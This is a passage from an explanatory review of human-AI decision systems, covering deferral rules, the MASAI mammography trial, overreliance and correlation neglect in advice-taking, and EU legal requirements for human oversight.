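The AI alone gets 903 right and the dermatologist alone gets 896. If the AI keeps the high band and the dermatologist takes the other two, together they get 588 + 264 + 80 = 932 right. That is 29 more than the AI alone, even though the dermatologist is less accurate overall.

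If the dermatologist has time for only 100 photographs, the clinic should send the low band. Each one adds 0.20 right answers on average, compared with 0.03 in the medium band. The total is then 923 right answers, and a quarter of the reading has produced 20 of the 29 extra ones.

Now suppose the low-confidence photographs are so blurred that the dermatologist also gets only 60 percent of them right. Sending both lower bands gives 912 correct instead of 932. If the dermatologist has time for only 100 photographs, sending the low band gives 903, the same as the AI alone, while sending 100 from the medium band gives 906. But the AI's confidence is the same as before, so a rule based only on that confidence would still send the blurred ones.

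A better rule compares the two parties on each case. The system should defer case x when

P(human right on x) − P(AI right on x) > c

where c is the cost of the human's time as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs the clinic €200 and a reading costs €10, c is 0.05. The original low band passes this test, because 100 readings cost €1,000 and prevent errors worth €4,000. The medium band fails, because 300 readings cost €3,000 and prevent errors worth €1,800.

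If the human's time is limited, designers can raise c, the penalty for deferring, until the deferred cases fit the time available. Here, any value between 0.03 and 0.20 selects exactly the 100 low-band photographs. Some research fixes the penalty in advance. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds 0.05 to an expert's loss for each consultation. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead lets the penalty vary with the state of the system, because experts can handle only so many cases. A case worth deferring when the queue is short may not be worth deferring when it is long.

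### Learning the rule from past cases

The formula requires the human's chance of being right on a case they haven't seen yet, so the system has to estimate it from past cases. Each training example contains the case, the right answer and the human's answer. Madras and colleagues showed in 2018 that accounting for the expert's strengths and biases can make a system more accurate and fairer than one that rejects difficult cases without considering who receives them. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag introduced a way to train a network to do this, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains and extends it.

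The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". All the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = −log(output for the right answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer")

The first term rewards the network for raising its output for the right answer. The second rewards it for raising its output for "defer", but only on cases the human got right. The outputs add up to a fixed total, so raising one of these leaves less for the other.

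Suppose the AI's preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability p, and the human is right with probability q. The average loss is lowest when the network's outputs for the preferred answer, the other answer and "defer" are in the proportions p, 1 − p and q. In the original low band these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80, or 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 after dividing by their sum. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the human. In the high band the outputs are 0.51, 0.01 and 0.48, so the AI answers the case itself. The trained network therefore applies the comparison rule with c set to zero.

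That result describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network trained on a limited number of human answers only approaches. Later research has dealt with poorly calibrated outputs, scarce human answers and choosing among several experts. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by De Toni and colleagues that finding the best deferral system is computationally infeasible in general, so practical methods have to approximate it.

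Most of these methods treat the human's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Their method makes the "defer" output depend on the time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

The researchers tested the method on image classification, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as that of three real annotators had. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the method raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also showed gains, but these used simulated experts, and the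 researchers had deliberately exaggerated the decline in the radiologist's accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. When the expert followed the expected pattern, withholding all feedback about their recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, and a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each time step did about as well. A clinic might therefore benefit considerably from just measuring accuracy at different hours. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. But the system receives feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when that expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

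### Giving the human a short list

The system can narrow a question down before handing it to the human by providing a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques, can produce such lists from almost any classifier that gives each answer a probability.

Suppose a tool chooses among five skin diagnoses. The clinic takes 999 past cases that the tool didn't train on and records the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis in each. The clinic then uses the 900th highest of these probabilities, say 0.15, as a cutoff. For each new patient, the doctor sees every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the tool gives 0.45 to melanoma, 0.30 to a harmless mole, 0.17 to a harmless keratosis and less than 0.10 to each of the other two, the doctor sees the first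 three, though in a clearer case the doctor might see only one.

If new patients resemble the past ones, the right diagnosis will be on the list at least 90 percent of the time, even if the tool's probabilities are poorly calibrated. But this guarantee is an average over all patients. The tool could list the right diagnosis for 837 of 900 easy cases but only 63 of 100 hard ones and still reach exactly 90 percent overall.

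A list helps if narrowing the choice prevents more mistakes than leaving out the right answer causes. Suppose doctors choosing among all five diagnoses are right 75 percent of the time. If they must instead choose from a list guaranteed to contain the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time, then to do better they have to pick correctly from more than 83 percent of the lists that contain it (0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83). If they pick correctly from 88 percent of those lists, their overall accuracy rises to 79 percent. Raising the guarantee to 99 percent would leave out fewer right answers, but the lists would be longer and help less.

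Conformal prediction can return a list of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a list of both answers gives the doctor no new information, so the method amounts to a rule for when to ask the human. Campagner and colleagues describe it as a way to build systems that defer, and mention work by Straitouri and colleagues on using it to achieve synergy.

### Automating a case or showing the AI's assessment

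A human who sees the AI's assessment may perform differently from one who doesn't, so designers have to decide what to show the human as well as whom to ask. There are too many possible arrangements to test each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reduces the problem to a single curve that designers can measure.

They consider true-or-false questions and a calibrated AI that gives a probability x that the statement is true. V(x) is the probability that a human who sees x classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decides instead, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So the designer compares

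V(x) with max(x, 1 − x)

and automates the case if the second number is larger. The economists call V a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about human behaviour. It already reflects people's biases and any loss of effort. This works if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, and not on how the designer selects cases or words the message.

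The researchers measured V by having 1,501 online participants each check 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was undecided (x = 0.5), participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI, so the best policy was to automate those cases and give people the rest. V also curved upward, which implies that people should see the AI's exact assessment of any case they receive. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants.

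| Who decides | What the human sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, human otherwise | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, human otherwise | No assessment of the individual case | 74.7% |
| Human always | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Human always | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| Human always | No assessment of the individual case | 68.9% |

Automating every case would have given about 73.3 percent. The best policy beat that by a small but statistically significant margin, so dividing the cases between people and the AI produced synergy. Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, but it added 3.5 points when people had to decide every case. Compared with showing people the AI's probability for every statement, the best policy also cut the average human time per statement from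 about 45 seconds to 20.

Predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five policies, although participants in that experiment had always seen the exact probability. The least accurate prediction was for the policy where people decided everything without the AI's assessment. They did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people.

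Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would send people far fewer cases than before, though still a substantial share, and its advantage over full automation would be negligible. The estimate required no new human experiment, because V describes the people and only the distribution of the AI's probabilities had changed.

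### Combining ratings at Google DeepMind

A simple confidence threshold can work when the human does better than the AI on hard cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested one at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

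The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Individual human raters averaged 75.1 percent, and the majority verdict of the several people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. The researchers then let the human majority decide whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which applied to 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Both did worse than they had overall, but the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points and the human majority's by only 9.

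Replacing the AI's verdict on those 280 sentences added about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, which counts as synergy and was a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone. But it took about 1,500 human ratings. At roughly 25 ratings an hour, each extra right answer took about two hours of work. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so a threshold fixed in advance might do slightly worse, though they found an improvement across a range of thresholds below 0.74.

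Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when the human raters could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. After the raters had more practice, this help no longer made a measurable difference. Unassisted individuals then averaged 82.7 percent on the full set, and the human-AI combination without assistance reached 90.3 percent. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the arrangement as people improve.

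### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest clinical test of routing by an AI's score is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI used an AI to decide which mammograms needed both. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers found. From April 2021 to December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

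In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a program called Transpara determined whether a second one did. It scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scored 10 had two readers. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after their own reading. The program also flagged roughly the highest-risk 1 percent of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

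| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings, recalling only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group. If they had recalled everyone the AI flagged, false alarms would have risen sharply.

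Single reading can find more cancers and still be unsafe if it misses dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the result rules out an increase that large. It doesn't establish a decrease, because the confidence interval includes 1.

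Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It would rise even if some of the additional cancers found would never have harmed the patient. The earlier analysis is somewhat reassuring because it found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

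The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked in one Swedish programme with one AI product and one brand of mammography machine. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from routing, because the same group also received the scores and marks. It also cannot test for synergy, because it had no group that the AI screened alone.

### How deferral goes wrong

#### Misleading confidence

Suppose the clinic defers photographs below 90 percent confidence, but the AI reports 95 percent for the low band, where it is right only 60 percent of the time. The AI would keep all 100 of those photographs, and the total number of correct answers would fall from 932 to 912. No human would read those photographs, so the staff might not discover the mistakes until patients came back. Reporting too little confidence also does harm. If the AI reported 80 percent for everything, the dermatologist would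 receive all 1,000 photographs and get 896 right, fewer than the AI would alone.

Designers can correct an AI's confidence scores if they have past cases with known outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in that bin that were true. But correct scores may still be useless for routing, because they also have to separate good answers from bad ones. An AI that reported 90.3 percent confidence for every photograph would be perfectly calibrated in the three-band example, but the clinic couldn't tell which 100 to defer. Sánchez cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that scored only 0.63 on this kind of separation when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the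 time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

#### Humans who see only the hard cases

The dermatologist scored 80 percent on the low band while reading all 1,000 photographs. Once deferral begins, they may spend the whole day on difficult ones. They may tire faster, and their skills may change over months. They also need to adjust how often they expect to see melanoma, because it may be more or less common among the deferred photographs than among all of them. In the fact-checking experiment, 65 percent of all statements were true, but only 57 percent of those that people received under the policy without AI assessments were. The researchers told participants the new figure, but a busy clinic might not think to tell its dermatologist.

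The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the risk scores partly for this reason. They wanted the radiologists to be less ready to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancers in women with high ones. Seeing selected cases doesn't always make people less accurate, but designers should measure human accuracy again on the cases people receive.

#### A changing mix of cases

Suppose a new camera produces more blurred pictures, so that the three bands contain 400, 300 and 300 photographs instead of 600, 300 and 100. Accuracy within each band stays the same. The AI alone now gets 827 right. Sending the two lower bands to the dermatologist would raise the total to 896, but would take 600 readings instead of 400. A dermatologist with time for only 100 readings can raise it to 847 at most, and the other 200 photographs in the lowest-confidence band go without a human reading or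 wait in a queue.

Fixed cut-offs can also select a different number of cases than planned. The makers of Transpara had set it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2 percent got that score. Updating the model can also move the same examination across a cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI on past examinations. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers given the highest score stayed at about 45 percent. If a programme sent only examinations with the highest score to two radiologists, more than half of the interval cancers would still get a single reading after the update.

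#### Errors that both parties share

In the low band, the AI gets 40 photographs wrong and the dermatologist gets 20 wrong. If the AI also gets all of those 20 wrong, a finer routing rule within the band can't improve on the 80 right answers the dermatologist gets alone. If the AI gets all 20 right, a perfect rule would give 100. For language models the room for improvement may be small, since Byun and Wilder found that the models' errors tend to coincide with people's.

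In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, researchers ran an AI on the earlier screening images of 46 women whose cancers had appeared after a clear result. The AI correctly located 16 of the cancers, so a second look guided by it might have caught some of them. Radiologists who reviewed the images knowing that cancer had followed still classified 19 of the 46 as true negatives. Changing which cases go to a radiologist and which go to the AI is unlikely to find cancers that neither can see in the image.

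## Presenting the AI's advice to the person who decides

Once a case has gone to a human, designers must choose whether to show that person the AI's assessment, and in what form. People make systematic mistakes when they combine advice with their own judgement, and even good advice that they are free to ignore can lead them to make worse decisions than they would have made alone.

To use advice well, a person has to judge how reliable they are on the case in front of them, how reliable the AI is on cases like it, and how much of the AI's evidence is new to them. Suppose a mole is equally likely to be melanoma or harmless before anyone assesses it. A dermatologist who is right on 80 percent of such moles thinks it is melanoma, which makes the odds of melanoma 4 to 1. An AI that is right on 90 percent of them classifies it as harmless, which is 9 to 1 evidence against melanoma. The odds fall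 to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent, so the dermatologist should accept the AI's answer. If the AI were right only 60 percent of the time, its answer would be only 1.5 to 1 evidence against melanoma, and the probability of melanoma would still be 73 percent. Both calculations assume that the two judgements rest on separate evidence, which is often false.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. One cause is that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a check takes three minutes, a person who checks every case and catches every error spends an hour checking for each error found. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without looking for other evidence or giving that evidence due weight. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*,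 had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

Underreliance means rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. People may also underrely on the AI because they know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the AI's conclusion, so their own view feels better supported.

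The same person can rely on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling staff to trust the AI more will probably reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and the net effect depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. To reduce both errors, people need a better way to tell when the AI is right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the dermatologist and the AI are each right 80 percent of the time, the starting odds are even, and both say melanoma. If their evidence is independent, each verdict multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1, which justifies 94 percent confidence. But if both read the same evidence in the same way, the AI would have agreed whether or not the dermatologist was right, so its verdict adds no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

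A dermatologist who acts as if the chance of melanoma is 94 percent when it is 80 can harm patients. Suppose an operation gives a patient with melanoma 1 unit of health and takes 9 units from a patient without it, so that it is worthwhile only when the chance of melanoma is above 90 percent. The dermatologist is 80 percent sure without advice and wouldn't operate, but feels 94 percent sure after the AI agrees, and operates. Among 100 such patients, 80 gain 1 unit each and 20 lose 9 each, for a net loss of 100 units. If the AI's agreement had been independent evidence, about 94 would gain and 6 would lose, for a net gain of 40.

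Double-counting can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a diagnosis depends on three independent signs, each 80 percent reliable. A doctor who sees all three and follows the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If an AI that has seen only the first sign reports the diagnosis that sign suggests, the doctor may count the report as a fourth sign. The vote then ends in a tie whenever the other two signs both contradict the first. If the doctor guesses in those cases, overall accuracy drops to 84.8 percent.

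Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it. In the model, the benefit of advice equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly, so advice does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

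In the main version, the person estimates a number, and the cost of a mistake is the squared error. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how informative a source is. Let p be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's, with T = p + h + a. The average errors are:

human alone = 1 / (p + h)

AI alone = 1 / (p + a)

advised person who ignores the overlap = 1/T + 2λa/T²

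The term 2λa/T² is the error that the overlap adds. The table shows the results of the formulas for p = h = 1 and an overlap of 0.6. Its last column gives the error of an ideal reasoner who accounts for the overlap.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Advised, double-counting | Advised, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
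| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the double-counting person slightly worse, the middling one produces synergy, and the strong one would do better alone. An ideal reasoner does better than either the person or the AI alone in every row. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI's advice helps the person. Above one half, advice does harm unless the AI's precision exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. When the overlap is above 0.75 in this example, any AI strong enough to help the person would do better alone.

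Amin and colleagues show that when an AI becomes more accurate by using more clues from the same pool, the share of its clues that the person already knows stays roughly constant. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss. They illustrate the value of independent evidence with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, but two independent flags raise it to 83 percent.

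### What 227 radiologists did with the advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large radiology experiment that looked for the possible mistake described in the model. (The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky is a separate study.) In the radiology experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnosis, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

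The AI outperformed 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have outperformed 86 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities gave assessments 18 percent closer to them on average, but their agreement with the panel did not improve. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

Although the average effect was zero, advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much an ideal reasoner would have changed its probability estimate in each case, and compared this with the change expected from someone who ignored the overlap. Error in the table is the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1, and it averaged 0.22 overall.

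| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, they multiplied the AI's evidence, in log odds, by 0.26 and their own by 0.88. An ideal reasoner would multiply both by 1. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" only for giving the AI more weight than one's own evidence.

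Someone can underweight advice and double-count it at the same time. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the probability at 20 percent. The AI reports 30 percent. If that were independent evidence, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 49 percent. With the measured weights, it rises to about 30 percent. But if the AI's figure reflects the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. And if shadows like this usually lead the AI to report 60 percent, its 30 percent is evidence against the condition, and the estimate should fall. Giving the AI less weight makes a move in the wrong direction smaller but doesn't reverse it. The researchers prove that underweighting alone would never make advice harmful, so the harm they observed points to double-counting.

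The researchers used these results to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. For cloudy areas in the lung, the best policy involved a radiologist in 51 percent of cases when a missed diagnosis was serious enough, and in most of those the radiologist did better without seeing the prediction. Seeing the prediction also slowed reading by about 4 percent. The experiment used past cases and a classifier that predates current models, and the researchers caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

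*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the correlation-neglect model and applies it to advice from language models. It adds a number for trust, which scales the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. The data come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and could revise their answer. Across the 2,199 answers analysed, accuracy rose from 61 percent before workers saw the AI's response to 82 percent after. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1 percent, below the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o reached alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from Llama's 78.7 percent alone.

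The workers gave the AI 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it, close to the radiologists' figure. The data were inconsistent with workers completely ignoring the overlap between their information and the AI's, but Kong and colleagues could not determine how much of it the workers took into account. Any neglect mattered little here, because the overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The radiologists and CheXpert, by contrast, used the same X-ray. Double-counting is therefore a greater concern where the person and the AI use the same image or file than where they bring different knowledge.

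The model also shows that low trust can protect people who double-count shared evidence. A person who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight can lose accuracy once the overlap exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.285, this can happen only once the overlap exceeds 0.86. Persuading people to trust the AI more without teaching them to recognise shared evidence could therefore make their decisions worse.

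### Order, confidence, explanations and pauses

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice keeps that judgement independent and gives the organisation the human-alone score it needs to test for synergy. But it also changes how people respond to the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. Recording an answer first therefore suits a workplace where people accept too much of the AI's advice. Where they already reject too much, as in most of the medical datasets Campagner and colleagues counted, it may lead them to reject even more.

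A system can show the AI's confidence to help people decide when to follow its advice. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that this brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability, but that this alone did not make the joint decisions more accurate. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw exact probabilities, and the uncertain ones misled them. A hospital that must have a human decide every case could show confident predictions and withhold uncertain ones. It would have to test this, because radiologists would soon learn that a missing prediction means the AI was uncertain.

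Amin and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that adding explanations to an AI's advice does not appear to reduce overreliance and has sometimes increased it. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Language models add a further difficulty because they write fluently even when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

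Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) varied how hard a task was and how much effort its explanations took to use. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer take less effort than doing the task unaided. When assessing a suspicious mole, a dermatologist can check a marked region more easily than a paragraph about why the model is confident.

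ChatBench offers some indirect support for this. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 percent of disagreements, while the real workers did so in 70 percent, and the rule scored 2.6 points higher. With Llama, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. The researchers attribute this to the workers' ability to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

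Another approach is to make people stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants. People had to ask for the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a software company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop them. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

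Training needs to teach people where the AI fails as well as how good it is overall. The radiologists received written instructions, a video, performance figures and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16 percent of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust cannot explain why they gave it so little weight. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had people practise on the kinds of case where an AI was unusually good or bad, and gave them feedback. This improved accuracy at finding traffic lights in blurred images by about 5 percent, but did not help with answering questions.

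What people learn about an AI's mistakes can also go out of date. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate version of an AI could lower the joint performance of person and AI by increasing overreliance. An organisation that trains its staff on one version should therefore show them the new version's mistakes before switching. Feedback also requires outcomes, which may take years to appear or never appear.

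### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Courts in many US states give judges a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the paper developed methods that use differences between judges who receive comparable cases. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

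People can also override an AI's advice because they have aims besides accurate prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants, who reoffend more often. That leniency is an error if judged only by predicted reoffending. But risk scores don't measure culpability, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable.

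Screeners at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. This shows that screeners noticed faulty scores, but it doesn't show how accurate their decisions were when the scores were correct, or whether more children were safe.

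Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions at a child welfare hotline. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points, though their effect on accuracy was less clear. In interviews, the workers described looking at the family's whole situation and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations.

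These settings seem to differ mainly in what the people knew. A screener hears the caller and can consult a family's records, so a mistake in the data behind the score need not mislead the screener. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case. Most of the bail judges had no comparable source of information, or did not use it well, and being free to override the algorithm did not make them better than it. An agency can examine this in its own cases by asking staff to record the fact behind each override, then checking whether the algorithm already had that fact.

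### The legal demand for a human

Despite this mixed record, European law often requires human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, from the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that influence hiring or access to credit. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system, which matters most for an AI that acts by itself.

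These duties do not apply yet. Under a regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

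Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the designs that reduced overreliance in experiments changed what people had to do. The article mentions overreliance but not underreliance, although the radiologists and the ChatBench workers both gave the AI's advice about a quarter of the weight it deserved. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If both people compare the same two blurred photographs, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, and overlooking this would be correlation neglect.

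Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, instead gives the person affected the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

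In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. This makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human, because the score is still covered when a bank employee merely passes on the result.

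### Whether the law should require one

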